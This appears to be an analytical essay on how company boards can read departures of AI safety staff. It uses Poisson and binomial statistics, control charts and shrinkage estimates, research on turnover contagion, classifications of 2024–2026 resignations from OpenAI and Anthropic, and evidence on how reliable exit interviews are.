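Departures from a safety team vary from quarter to quarter by chance, even if the company keeps perfect records and has a good comparison group. Suppose a team of 30 has a normal rate of 0.20 departures per person-year, the rate that SignalFire's retention figure implies for OpenAI as a whole. If the company replaces each leaver immediately, it will lose six people a year on average, or 1.5 a quarter. Some quarters will have no departures and others three or four, even if nothing at the company changes.

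### A threshold of five in a quarter

The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently and at a constant average rate. If the average is λ, the probability of exactly k departures is λ^k × e^(−λ) ÷ k!, where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. With an average of 1.5, the probability of exactly two departures is 1.5² × 0.223 ÷ 2, or 25%.

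| Departures in a quarter | Normal rate (average 1.5) | Doubled rate (average 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.3% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 33.5% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 25.1% | 22.4% |
| 3 | 12.6% | 22.4% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 16.8% |
| 5 or more | 1.9% | 18.5% |

Suppose the board sets its threshold at five departures in a quarter. At the normal rate, the probability of four or fewer departures is 98.1%, so a false alarm would occur in about 2% of quarters, or roughly once every 13 years, which few directors would object to.

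The threshold is much worse at catching a real change. If the departure rate doubles, the team crosses the threshold in only about 18% of quarters. If the rate stays doubled for a year, there is a 44% chance (0.815⁴) that the board sees no alarm in any of the four quarters. A quiet quarter is not very reassuring either, because 42% of quarters at the doubled rate have two departures or fewer.

Lowering the threshold to four raises the chance of catching a doubled rate within a year to 82%, but it also raises the chance of a false alarm in a normal year from 7% to 24%. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on how the board responds to an alarm. If it asks the head of personnel for a written explanation, one unnecessary request every four years or so is a small burden, but the board will want to be surer before delaying a launch.

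A larger team improves detection more than a better threshold does. A team of 120 with the same departure rate would expect six departures a quarter. A threshold of 12 would again give a false alarm in about 2% of quarters, but would detect a doubled rate in 54% of quarters. No frontier AI company can expand its safety staff just to improve its statistics, so boards will have to accept that they can detect only large changes quickly.

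### How unusual the 2024 count was

Kokotajlo estimated that 14 of OpenAI's 30 AGI safety staff left in about eight months, which is a large change. He meant to count the whole group, not a sample, so if his figures are right, the 47% departure rate has no sampling error. The staff's underlying tendency to leave is still uncertain, because the same conditions could by chance have produced 11 departures or 17.

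A 95% confidence interval gives a range for that tendency. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) method finds the lowest probability of leaving at which 14 or more departures out of 30 would happen at least 2.5% of the time, and the highest at which 14 or fewer would. These are about 28% and 66%. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) explains that such an interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is, but is wider than approximate ones. Here the usual approximations give about 30% to 64%, so the choice of method hardly matters.

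At the normal rate of 0.20, each person would have had a 12.5% chance of leaving within eight months, well below the bottom of the range. The chance of losing 14 or more of the 30 would have been about 5 in a million. This figure comes from the binomial distribution, which suits a group that nobody joins. It is the sum of C(30, k) × 0.125^k × 0.875^(30 − k) for every k from 14 to 30, where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 30.

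That figure alone does not settle the matter for a director, because three of the assumptions behind it are doubtful.

Kokotajlo defined the group after many of its members had left, and he may have remembered the colleagues who resigned more easily than those who stayed. If a neutral rule had put 60 people in the group, and the same 14 had left, the chance of at least 14 departures at the normal rate would rise from 5 in a million to 1.4%. If the rule had included all of the roughly 110 people on the wider safety staff, and nobody else had left, the 14 departures would be about what the normal rate predicts (13.7).

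Reporters may also have written about this group because its losses were so striking, but that selection is unlikely to explain losses this large. If reporters had been watching 1,000 teams of 30, the chance that any of them would lose 14 people at the normal rate would be about 0.5%.

The baseline, which comes from SignalFire's figures for all OpenAI employees, may also be too low. If the normal departure rate for AI researchers in 2024 was 0.40, the chance of 14 or more departures was about 0.4%, which is nearly a thousand times the first estimate but still small.

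The calculation also treats the 30 people's decisions as independent. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the exits were not "a coordinated thing" and that people were individually giving up, but colleagues can influence one another without coordinating.

### Whether quitting spreads

In the best-known study of this, *Turnover Contagion* (2009), Felps, Mitchell and colleagues surveyed employees about their "job embeddedness", meaning how well they fitted their job and community, how many ties they had there, and what they would give up by leaving. They then tracked who resigned. At an American company that ran golf courses, clubs and resorts, 2,001 of the 8,663 people sampled across 1,037 departments resigned within 18 months. At a bank in the Midwest, 60 of the 234 people sampled across 45 branches resigned within two years.

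People were less likely to resign if their colleagues were firmly attached to their jobs, even after the researchers accounted for each person's own attachment, satisfaction, age and length of service, and for local unemployment. When colleagues' average attachment was one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between a typical workplace and one in the top sixth), a person's chance of resigning in a year fell from 15.4% to 8.5% at the leisure company and from 12.9% to 4.2% at the bank. At the bank, the researchers also asked whether people had been updating their CVs, going to interviews or talking to colleagues about new jobs, and colleagues' answers appeared to explain much of the effect.

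Felps and his co-authors acknowledge that they measured contagion indirectly. They did not record what any employee saw or heard a colleague do, or test whether one resignation caused another. Some departments may simply have had a bad manager, which would make everyone there more likely to look for another job.

*Who Is Leaving and Why?* (Sajjadiani, Kammeyer-Mueller and Benson, 2023) came closer to measuring how one exit affects the next. It followed 1,620 shops over 22 months and estimated that each resignation led to an average of 0.23 further resignations, each dismissal to 0.17, and each layoff to 2.2. The effects were concentrated among people whose performance was similar to the leaver's. The University of British Columbia's summary, *When employees leave their jobs, coworkers call it quits* (2023), adds that people resigned soon after a layoff announcement but took longer to follow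 a colleague who had resigned. Dismissing someone who was disruptive or did little work could make good colleagues stay longer, but dismissing a strong performer without a clear justification encouraged other strong performers to leave. Nobody has tested whether AI researchers react as shop workers do, but if they do, OpenAI's disputed dismissals in October 2026 could lead to more resignations than ordinary dismissals would.

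Other evidence points to a weaker effect. *Network Contagion in Financial Labor Markets* (AlKetbi, Yam and colleagues, 2025) used the Hong Kong regulator's register of 121,883 finance professionals, which has more reliable dates than LinkedIn. People were 23% more likely to leave if over 30% of their colleagues had left in the previous six months. A team of 30 would have to lose at least ten people to pass that threshold, and the departure rate for the remaining 20 would then rise only from 0.20 to about 0.25. Colleagues' departures help predict a person's own, but the study doesn't establish that they cause it, since everyone at a failing firm has the same reason to leave.

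Losing a colleague does not in itself seem to make people leave. *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger and Heining, 2019) compared roughly 34,000 small German firms where a worker had died unexpectedly with similar firms where nobody had. The remaining workers became more likely to stay, and earned about 0.6% more in the year after the death. The paper's explanation is that the firms found it hard to replace the dead worker from outside and so valued the others more. A resignation differs from a death mainly in what colleagues can learn from it, for example that better jobs are available or that someone they respect has lost faith in the employer. The size of this effect in an AI laboratory is unknown. *The turnover contagion process* (Porter and Rigby, 2021) reviewed 42 papers and found no clear agreement even on what turnover contagion is.

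### What clustering does to the calculation

If departures come in clusters, a team with the same average will have more quiet quarters and more very bad ones. Suppose the team of 30 still loses an average of 1.5 people a quarter, but always in pairs, which is an average of 0.75 pairs. It then crosses the threshold of five only when three or more pairs leave in a quarter. The chance of that is 4.1%, more than twice the 1.9% chance if people leave independently.

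The estimate from shops gives a similar result. If each resignation leads to an average of 0.23 more, and each of those can lead to others, then about 1.16 of the 1.5 departures a quarter start independently and the rest follow from them. The chance of five or more departures in a quarter rises to 5.3%, or about one false alarm every five years. The 5.3% is probably somewhat too high, because it assumes that people who follow a colleague out do so in the same quarter.

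Clustering changes the conclusion about 2024 much more, because the original calculation depended on the 14 departures being independent. The table shows the chance of losing at least 14 people from the group under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance |
|---|---|
| 30 people, rate of 0.20, independent decisions | 5 in a million |
| People leave or stay in pairs | 0.1% |
| People leave or stay in groups of five | 3% |
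| The normal rate is 0.40 | 0.4% |
| The normal rate is 0.40 and people leave in pairs | 4% |
| The group has 60 members | 1.4% |

"5 in a million" is not a reliable estimate of the chance that the departures were a coincidence, because two substantial changes to the assumptions together raise it to about 4%. Ordinary turnover is still a poor explanation at 4%, but the evidence is then only about as strong as researchers routinely accept for a single finding, and many such findings turn out to be wrong. The calculation also doesn't account for why people left, so it would give the same answer if all 14 had left for higher pay.

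Clustering also affects how much a board can learn about the company's conduct. If a respected team leader resigns over a shortened test and four colleagues follow mainly to keep working with her, the board has learned only one person's judgement about the test, even though the team has lost the capacity of five people. Clustering doesn't prove that people influenced one another, because departures also cluster when several people's shares vest on one date or a company closes their team.

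### Charts for rare events

Hospitals and factories have long used control charts to separate real changes from chance. The standard chart plots a count over time between two limits, three standard deviations above and below the average, and someone investigates any point outside them. But JMP's *Rare Event Control Charts* (2024), part of the manual for a statistics program, warns that traditional charts tend to be ineffective for infrequent events. For the team of 30, the standard deviation is √1.5, or 1.22, so the limits are 5.2 and −2.2. The chart would not alert the board until six people left in a quarter, and it could never show an improvement, because departures can't fall below zero.

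A rolling window is the simplest alternative. Each quarter, the company adds up the departures of the previous 12 months. The team of 30 expects six, and the chance of 12 or more at any one check is 2% if the rate is normal. If the company loses three people in each of four quarters, it never reaches the quarterly threshold of five, but the rolling total reaches 12 and sets off an alarm. The total is slow to react because it includes data up to a year old. It can also fall just because a bad quarter has dropped out of the window.

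A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running score of how far departures have exceeded an allowance. With an allowance of two a quarter, the company adds each quarter's departures to the score, subtracts two, and resets the score to zero if it becomes negative. A score of five triggers an alarm. If the company has 0, 4, 3 and 4 departures in successive quarters, the scores are 0, 2, 3 and 5. Because of the reset, the quiet first quarter does not offset the later losses. The alarm goes off in the fourth quarter, although no quarter had five departures and the year's total of 11 is one short of the rolling threshold.

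If departures are independent, this chart detects a doubled rate after 5.4 quarters on average, the same as the simple threshold of five departures in a quarter. But it gives a false alarm about once every 24 years, compared with every 13 for the threshold. Lowering the chart's alarm score to four detects the doubling about one quarter sooner, with roughly as many false alarms as the simple threshold.

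Counting by calendar quarter can also split a cluster of departures. If three people leave in the last two weeks of March and two in the first week of April, neither quarter's count includes all five. A time-between-events chart avoids this by plotting the number of days from each departure to the next. *SPC Charts for Rare Events* explains that if events follow a Poisson distribution, the gaps between them follow an exponential one. The team of 30 has an average gap of 61 days, so the chance of a gap of t days or less is 1 − e^(−t/61).

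A short gap between two departures is weak evidence, because even at the normal rate about 5% of departures come within three days of the previous one. Timing several departures together is more informative. At the normal rate, the chance that four more people leave within 60 days of any given departure is 1.8%. The company could therefore alert the board on the day of the fifth departure, without waiting for the quarter to end. But checking after every departure, about six times a year, creates more chances of a false alarm than a quarterly count does.

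A long gap between departures can signal an improvement, but by the usual three-sigma standard, the team would need to go about 400 days without a departure. *SPC Charts for Rare Events* gives a similar example of a maternity unit, which would need at least 518 successive deliveries without a case of asphyxia (a baby deprived of oxygen) to show that its rate had fallen.

### Borrowing strength from the rest of the company

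Bayesian shrinkage uses the company-wide departure rate to steady the estimate for a small team. It starts with a prior, which expresses what somebody believes before seeing the data. *Calibrated Bayesian Credible Intervals for Binomial Proportions* (Lyles, Weiss and Waller, 2019) discusses intervals from priors such as the uniform, which treats every proportion as equally likely. For shrinkage, the company uses a more informative prior, centred on its overall rate.

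Suppose the overall departure rate is 0.20 per person-year and the company gives it the same weight as 30 person-years of data. The company then adds six departures (0.20 × 30) and 30 person-years to each team's own figures.

| Team | Departures | Person-years | Raw rate | Rate after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people for a year | 2 | 5 | 0.40 | (2 + 6) ÷ (5 + 30) = 0.23 |
| 50 people for a year | 20 | 50 | 0.40 | (20 + 6) ÷ (50 + 30) = 0.33 |
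| Kokotajlo's 30, over eight months | 14 | 14.85 | 0.94 | (14 + 6) ÷ (14.85 + 30) = 0.45 |

The five-person team's estimate falls almost to the company average, because two departures are weak evidence. The 50-person team's estimate keeps a larger share of the gap between its raw rate and that average. The estimate for Kokotajlo's group is less than half its raw rate but more than twice the company's rate.

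The choice of 30 person-years makes a large difference. A company with many teams can estimate a suitable weight from how much the teams' rates usually differ, giving the overall rate more weight if teams tend to be alike. A company with only a few teams has to guess. Management could also make nearly any team look normal by choosing a heavy weight. With 300 person-years, for example, the estimate for Kokotajlo's group would be 0.24.

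A more basic objection is that shrinkage treats the safety team as typical until the data show otherwise. A board monitors safety staff separately because they may have reasons to leave that other employees don't share. Shrinkage is therefore better for ranking a company's many small teams than for deciding whether to worry about its safety team.

### What directors can read unaided

A director can read a rolling total without knowing statistics if the expected value is beside it, as in "12 in the past year; we would normally expect six." A list of departure dates is just as easy to read and often makes bunching obvious. A cumulative-sum chart takes a few minutes to explain, and then a director only has to check whether the line has crossed the limit. Someone with statistical training still has to choose the allowance and the limit. A statistician has to be on hand whenever shrinkage is used,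 because a director who sees 14 departures reported as a rate of 0.45 will reasonably ask why some departures seem to be missing.

Evidence from English hospital boards suggests that directors rarely see how chance may affect the figures unless someone makes an effort to show them. *Considering chance in quality and safety performance measures* (Schmidtke, Poots and colleagues, 2016) examined 1,488 charts in the papers of 30 boards and found that only 6% gave any indication of the role of chance. *Control Charts*, a CLAHRC WM research briefing on those findings, recommended training board members until they were comfortable with control charts and giving staff simple software to make them.

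Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention*, tested whether training increased hospitals' use of control charts. They randomly assigned 16 hospitals that were not using the charts to receive training immediately or later, and 15 took part. Board members were trained for 90 minutes and analysts for three hours. About five months later, the share of safety and quality charts that were control charts had risen by 29 percentage points in the trained hospitals and by 30 points in the others. After adjusting for the hospitals' starting levels, the researchers estimated that training raised the share by nine points, with a 95% interval from −34 to 52, so the trial was far too small to tell whether training works. They think the untrained hospitals may have picked up the practice from a national campaign. They counted charts in board papers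 and did not test whether directors made better decisions with them.

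## Why safety staff leave

Safety staff may leave in protest, for a better salary or to look after a parent, and most people who leave a job have more than one reason. A board therefore needs to know why staff left as well as how many did.

### Eight reasons

| Reason | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Disagreement over safety conduct | The company took a risk, or ignored one, in a way the person objected to |
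| Lack of resources or authority | The person's team did not get the staff, computing power or influence it needed |
| Limits on publication | The company restricted what the person could publish |
| Better conditions elsewhere | The same work would go better at a rival, a nonprofit, a university or a public body |
| Money | A higher offer, or enough wealth to stop working |
| Founding a company | The person wanted to start their own |
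| Exhaustion | Stress, overwork or poor mental health |
| Private life | Family, health, study or a move |

A company should record every reason that applies, because recording only one loses information. Percentages then depend on whether the company counts people or reasons. If ten leavers give 20 reasons in total and six of them mention safety conduct, that is 60% of the people but 30% of the reasons. The share of people is easier to interpret because it doesn't fall when one leaver gives many other reasons.

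Some reasons for leaving overlap. A researcher who complains that her team had too few processors for its tests is describing a lack of resources, and perhaps also a disagreement over safety conduct. The company should also keep an "other" category, because some people leave when they feel they have finished what they came to do.

### How a decision to leave begins

Early theories of turnover mostly assumed that people become dissatisfied, look for another job and leave when they find a better one. In 1994 the management researchers Thomas Lee and Terence Mitchell proposed the unfolding model. They argued that the decision to leave often starts with a single event, which they called a shock. The event can be good or bad and need not involve work. Examples include a job offer, a pregnancy, a merger and an argument with a manager.

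After a shock, some people carry out a plan they already had, such as going back to university once their shares vest, with little further thought. Others find that the event conflicts with their values or goals, and either resign without another job to go to or compare some alternatives first. Lee and Mitchell also allowed for people who leave without any shock, because their dissatisfaction has built up slowly.

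Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that his concerns about OpenAI's culture began before the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, but that the crisis and the removal of three safety-minded directors "sort of sealed the deal". He resigned about five months later. In DesPardes' *Why the OpenAI Team In Charge of Safeguarding Humanity Imploded*, an anonymous insider described trust in Altman "collapsing bit by bit". Rosie Campbell's farewell message in November 2024 cited Miles Brundage's departure and the closure of their team.

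One event can lead to departures in several quarters because people take different lengths of time to act. When Richard Ngo resigned a year after the crisis, he wrote that he still had unanswered questions about the previous twelve months. If he meant the crisis, it contributed to two resignations seven months apart that would look unrelated in a quarterly count. A company could find such links by asking departing employees what first made them think of leaving and when it happened.

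### What people said in 2024

Jan Leike gave the most specific reasons. As Transformer reported, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time" and had reached a breaking point. He said safety had taken second place to products, and that his team was "struggling for compute" (the processors needed to run experiments), although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. His reasons therefore fall under both safety conduct and lack of resources. In a closing message quoted by Fortune (2024), he told OpenAI's employees that he believed they could change its culture and was counting on them.

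John Schulman, who was due to take over Leike's work, resigned less than three months later and contradicted him on resources. According to the Ukrainian outlet Channel 24, Schulman wrote that he wanted to return to hands-on technical research and concentrate on alignment, the work of making AI systems follow human intentions. He added that lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving, and that its leaders were committed to investing in it. Both men could be right if OpenAI provided more computing power after Leike's complaint. Schulman may also have been polite, since a co-founder has good reasons to stay on friendly terms. His stated reason still fits the category of better conditions elsewhere.

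In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage explained that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its researchers' work from so many angles, that he couldn't publish on every topic he thought important. He considered some restrictions reasonable and had helped write several versions of the rules, but felt the restrictions had "become too much". He also wanted to be less biased and to be seen as independent, and he had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought the company needed to do. He found it hard to say which reason mattered most.

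Other evidence suggests that publication caused friction at OpenAI. Kokotajlo complained that the company's lobbyists influenced what researchers could publish. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman had rebuked Helen Toner, then a director, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company.

Ngo's reasons were mixed too. "There was no single main driver of my decision," he wrote in a message quoted by Data Center Dynamics. The unanswered questions had made it harder for him to trust that his work would benefit the world in the long term. This was a loss of trust in the company rather than an objection to a particular test or release.

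Neither Ilya Sutskever nor Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, publicly cited a dispute over safety as a reason for leaving OpenAI. Murati wrote that she wanted time and space for her own exploration. El Observador notes that later reports linked her exit to internal tension over the pace of development, while OpenAI maintained it was a personal decision. Sutskever and Murati both later founded AI companies. Sutskever named his Safe Superintelligence, so safety may well have influenced his decision to leave.

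### A strict and a loose total

Of the 22 known safety departures from OpenAI in 2024, 19 were resignations. Press accounts and the employees' own messages give a public explanation or comment for 11 of the 19. These counts exclude Murati because she did not mainly work on safety.

Under a strict rule, a resignation counts as a safety protest only if the person publicly gave the company's handling of safety as a main reason for leaving. Under a loose rule, it counts if the person publicly expressed any doubt about the company's approach to safety, its readiness or its mission, even if they didn't say this was why they left.

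| Person | Public statement | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly | Yes | Yes |
| Leike | Safety came second to products; too little computing power | Yes | Yes |
| Saunders | Compared AI development to the Titanic | No | Yes |
| Krueger | Shared colleagues' concerns and had others | No | Yes |
| Wainwright | Trusted the company's mission much less than before | No | Yes |
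| Markov | Feared the company's charter could become a smokescreen | No | Yes |
| Brundage | Publication limits and independence; no company is ready for AGI | No | Yes |
| Ngo | Several reasons, including lost trust | No | Yes |
| Campbell | Unsettled by changes; no place left for her work | No | Yes |
| Schulman | Hands-on alignment work; denied a lack of support | No | No |
| Sutskever | No safety dispute mentioned | No | No |

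The strict total is two and the loose total is nine. These are 11% and 47% of the 19 resignations, or 18% and 82% of the 11 people with a known statement. A critic of OpenAI could therefore use these records to claim that four in five leavers had doubts about the company, and a defender could use them to reply that one in nine had resigned over safety.

Several of the classifications are debatable. Counting Krueger and Wainwright under the strict rule would double its total from two to four. Brundage is a weak case even under the loose rule, because he wrote that OpenAI's leaders would mostly agree that no company was ready.

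The eight people without a known statement matter even more. If all of them had unspoken doubts, the loose total rises to 17 of 19, or 89%. Some may have had nothing to complain about, and others may have feared losing their shares, which OpenAI tied to its exit agreements. A board should see the number of people without a known statement beside the two totals, instead of a percentage that leaves them out.

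### The resignations of 2026

The same rules give an equally wide range for five researchers who resigned in 2026.

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, shared a letter with colleagues that he said explained his decision to leave, but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) found no specific reason in it. He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" but gave no examples. The Independent pointed out that he warned of a series of connected crises, not only AI. His letter counts under the loose rule but contains almost nothing an investigator could follow up.

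Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation from OpenAI in a New York Times essay the same week. She objected to the company's plans for advertising and feared that ChatGPT could manipulate its users. Her stated reason satisfies the strict rule only if "safety" includes commercial manipulation. It is also unclear whether she was safety staff. ABC15's *AI safety shake-up* grouped her with the researchers who build safety guardrails, while Entrepreneur called her simply a researcher.

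In late August, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack. Two weeks later, in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argued that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that the public can't see what happens inside them. He wanted to show that independent checks were possible. His complaint was "not about one particular company", though he thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. Josh Engels likewise left Google DeepMind for independent safety research at about the same time, after raising concerns about increasingly capable systems, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

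Jacob Coxon was far more direct, writing of OpenAI and Anthropic, "Neither company is acting responsibly," as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. His statement satisfies the strict rule, but he had worked on training models, not on a safety team. All five researchers count under the loose rule, but only Coxon counts under the strict rule, plus Hitzig if manipulation is a safety matter. If the company also excludes everyone outside its safety teams, the strict total could be zero.

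### Strain and exhaustion

On 22 September 2026, the Financial Times reported on stress among AI safety staff. According to an account by the Korean broadcaster SBS, *AI 기업, 우리 목숨 걸고 도박"…안전 우려에 떠나는 연구원들*, several employees of the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before release, had taken sick leave because of stress. Sources blamed tight testing schedules and worry about how fast the technology was improving. A Google DeepMind employee called making AI safer an impossible task and said many people were resigning or taking leave for their mental health.

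Exhaustion appears to be a more important reason for leaving in the report than in public resignation letters. People may be less willing to announce that they are worn out than that they have a principled objection. However, the evidence comes largely from anonymous sources and does not include the number of people affected or the size of their teams.

AISI is a useful comparison because it doesn't sell models. Stress among its staff can't be a reaction to their own employer's launch plans, although companies' release dates affect their workload. A former AISI employee quoted in Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* attributed some of the stress to a belief common in the field, saying that people who think they are working on the world's most important problem can create a stressful and sometimes toxic workplace. A company that behaved well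 could therefore still lose exhausted safety staff.

A person can also be both exhausted and afraid of AI. In February 2026 Hieu Pham, then an OpenAI employee, wrote that he finally felt "the existential threat that AI is posing", according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). He later left the company and described the damage to his mental health as real and frightening. If an exit form allowed only one reason, he or his manager would have to choose between the two.

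The Financial Times also counted more than a dozen senior researchers who, over two years, had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind after expressing concern about safety. El Observador listed only five departures in roughly the same period: Ngo, Campbell, Sharma, Coxon and Caitlin Kalinowski, a hardware executive who left OpenAI over its agreement with the Pentagon. El Observador published too early to include Benton's statement, and it left out Brundage and Hitzig, so the Financial Times probably counted more people mostly because it used looser criteria and had better sources.

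### What behaviour adds

People who leave may hide their reasons, or not fully know them, so a board might prefer to look at what they do. It can fairly easily find out where a person goes, how much money they give up, and whether they stay in the field.

Someone who moves to another safety team presumably still wants to do the work, which makes it more likely, but not certain, that the old employer was the problem. Leike and Schulman both moved from OpenAI to Anthropic within a few months of each other, but Leike had condemned OpenAI's priorities and Schulman had praised its support for alignment research. Their destination fits both explanations equally well. Destinations are more informative when many people leave one company for employers that offer something it lacks. For example, Benton and Engels both moved to independent work, which fits Benton's argument that companies need outside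 scrutiny.

Giving up money is better evidence, because few people do it casually. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) reports that Coxon resigned about two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest. The company was also preparing to go public, so he almost certainly did not leave for financial reasons. Kokotajlo said he had given up his OpenAI shares to remain free to criticise the company. That shows how much he wanted to speak, not why he left, although in his case the two are obviously connected.

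Employees who forfeit unvested shares are not necessarily leaving over safety concerns. Most people who leave a fast-growing AI company have some unvested shares, and Pham presumably lost his when he went back to Vietnam. Someone who can no longer bear the work may leave just before a vesting date for that reason alone. The value of the forfeited shares can also overstate the loss. If a researcher forfeits shares worth $2 million and a rival pays her $1.8 million to compensate, her net loss is $200,000. Her old employer knows exactly how much she forfeited but can only guess how much the rival paid her.

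A rival's offer is an unlikely motive when someone leaves the field altogether. Sharma, for example, said he was leaving partly to write poetry. But leaving the field does not show that someone is protesting sincerely, since people also leave because they are exhausted, rich or needed at home. Sincere critics may also stay in the field. Leike and Benton made much more specific criticisms than Sharma and continued to work on AI safety.

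A departing employee's behaviour is most useful for checking the stated reason for leaving. If a manager records that someone left for money, but the person forfeited a large block of shares to join a nonprofit, the record is probably wrong.

### Disagreement without misconduct

A sceptic could accept everything these people said and still deny that their departures are evidence that the company failed. Safety researchers often have strong views about how fast anyone should build powerful AI. A company that openly chooses to move faster may lose the people who disagree, even if it follows its own rules and obeys the law.

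Much of the evidence supports this reading. Brundage wrote that working at OpenAI was a good choice in many or most cases, and he approved of recent additions to its board. Benton blamed competition across the industry. Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first". This is mainly an objection to the company's strategy of staying at the frontier so that less careful rivals don't lead.

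Many people who share these fears stay. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. El Observador reports that 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the United States to support an international effort to deliberately slow AI development. A resignation may therefore reflect someone's view of how they can best reduce the risk more than anything they saw at work.

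The sceptical reading fits Leike less well. His complaint about priorities might reflect a disagreement over strategy, but OpenAI had promised his team a fifth of its computing power, and he said the team was short of it. OpenAI's board could have checked the promise against the company's usage records. Of the nine people in the loose total, only Leike is known to have publicly made an allegation that a director could check so directly. Others may have kept similar complaints confidential.

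A company can ask every departing employee whether it broke a promise, a policy or a law, and what record would show it. If the employee gives a date and a document, the company should investigate. A concern such as "we are building this too fast" is about strategy, which is the board's responsibility, so the board should discuss it. The directors may decide that the strategy is right, but they should know if most departing safety staff think it is dangerous.

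## What exit interviews and exit themes can show

Asking departing employees whether the company broke a promise helps the board only if they answer truthfully. Nobody else can reliably answer for them. Even Kokotajlo could only suspect why some of his former colleagues had left OpenAI, according to Fortune. The obvious time to ask is the exit interview, but researchers have doubted since at least the 1960s that people give their real reasons for leaving then. A board that receives counts of exit themes (reasons for leaving sorted into categories) may mostly be seeing what people thought was safe to say.

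### Answers that change after people leave

Researchers usually test exit interviews by asking the same people again after they have left. In *Validity of Exit Interviews* (1969), Lefkowitz and Katz compared the reasons people gave in the interview with those they later gave in a questionnaire. König, Richter and Isak report in *Exit interviews as a tool to reduce parting employees’ complaints* that the two sets agreed only weakly. The departing employees had apparently withheld information and opinions in the interview and chosen more socially acceptable reasons.

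The exit-interview figures that personnel textbooks quote most often come from Zarandona and Camuso (1985). At the exit interview, 38% of leavers gave pay and benefits as their reason and 4% blamed their supervisor. Eighteen months later, 12% gave pay and benefits and 24% blamed their supervisor. A board that saw only the first answers might have raised salaries and overlooked problems with supervisors.

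Feinberg and Jeppeson (2000) also found distorted answers in retail exit interviews. In *Human Resource Practitioners’ Perceived Usefulness of the Exit Interview Process*, Johns cites their warning that a company trying to reduce turnover by acting on exit interviews may do more harm than good.

These studies treat the later answer as more honest because a former employee has less to lose. That assumption is reasonable for complaints about a manager, but memories and opinions also change. Someone whose new job pays well may forget how much the old salary annoyed them. If the two answers differ, at least one is unreliable or incomplete, but it isn't always the first.

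People may hold back in an exit interview because they need a reference, want to return one day or hope to stay on good terms with colleagues. König and colleagues explain this with Spence's signalling theory. Each side wants to leave a good impression on the other, so neither is entirely candid.

We don't know how far findings from shops apply to AI researchers. A researcher with three job offers hardly needs a reference from an old manager. But few companies train frontier models, and many people who work on safety know one another, so a reputation for being difficult could harm a researcher's career. Hinrichs (1975) compared professionals' answers to a questionnaire with their answers in interviews by the company and by a consultant. König and colleagues list that study among those that found distorted answers, so professionals evidently aren't always candid.

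At an AI company, though, exit themes could overstate safety concerns as well as understate them. A shop assistant who is fed up with a supervisor can safely blame low pay. For an AI researcher, concern about safety may be a more respectable reason than money, so someone who leaves for money might prefer to cite safety. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, takes the cynical view that some public resignations advertise the person leaving or their next company.

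### Who gets an interview

In 2017, König and colleagues surveyed 164 Germans who had resigned from a job. Only 67, or 41%, had had an exit interview. For 54 of those 67, the interviewer was their direct supervisor, who may well have been the person they most wanted to complain about. The interviews lasted 26 minutes on average, and most took place on the last day or the day before.

Seven of the 33 people who resigned on poor terms, for example in anger or without giving a reason, had an exit interview, compared with 60 of the 131 who resigned politely. Those who left on poor terms made up 20% of all leavers but only 10% of those interviewed. An AI company with the same pattern would hear less often from the people most likely to be angry with it.

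In a survey by König and colleagues, people who had an exit interview felt more committed to their former employer (2.93 against 2.37 on a five-point scale) and complained about it less (2.03 against 2.30), apparently because they felt it had treated them with respect. König and colleagues therefore recommend exit interviews to protect the employer's reputation, and advise personnel departments against using them to find out why people leave. This is worrying for a board, because an interview that soothes an unhappy researcher may also make the directors less likely to hear the complaint. The survey can't establish that the interviews caused the difference, since people who left on good terms were more likely to get one. The sample also isn't representative, because participants were found through personal contacts and social networks.

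Personnel staff seem to trust exit interviews more than researchers do. Johns surveyed 57 practitioners in Australia, and 90% of them thought leavers answered honestly. Nearly 88% said their employer held the interview on the last day, when people are also handing in equipment and saying goodbye. About 48% put a transcript in the employee's file, which gives a cautious person good reason to say little. Of those who answered a question about results, 61% knew of no policy or procedure that had changed because of the interviews. Johns started with ten practitioners and asked them to pass the survey on, so these shares may not be typical.

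### OpenAI's exit agreements

People leaving OpenAI once had a much stronger reason to keep quiet. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that they had to sign a confidentiality agreement and a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, or lose their vested shares. For many employees, those shares were most of what they had earned there. OpenAI had used such terms since at least 2019. They became public because Kokotajlo refused to sign, even though he expected to lose his shares, and then described the terms to Piper.

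OpenAI changed the terms within about a week. It told former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and would not do so. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them.

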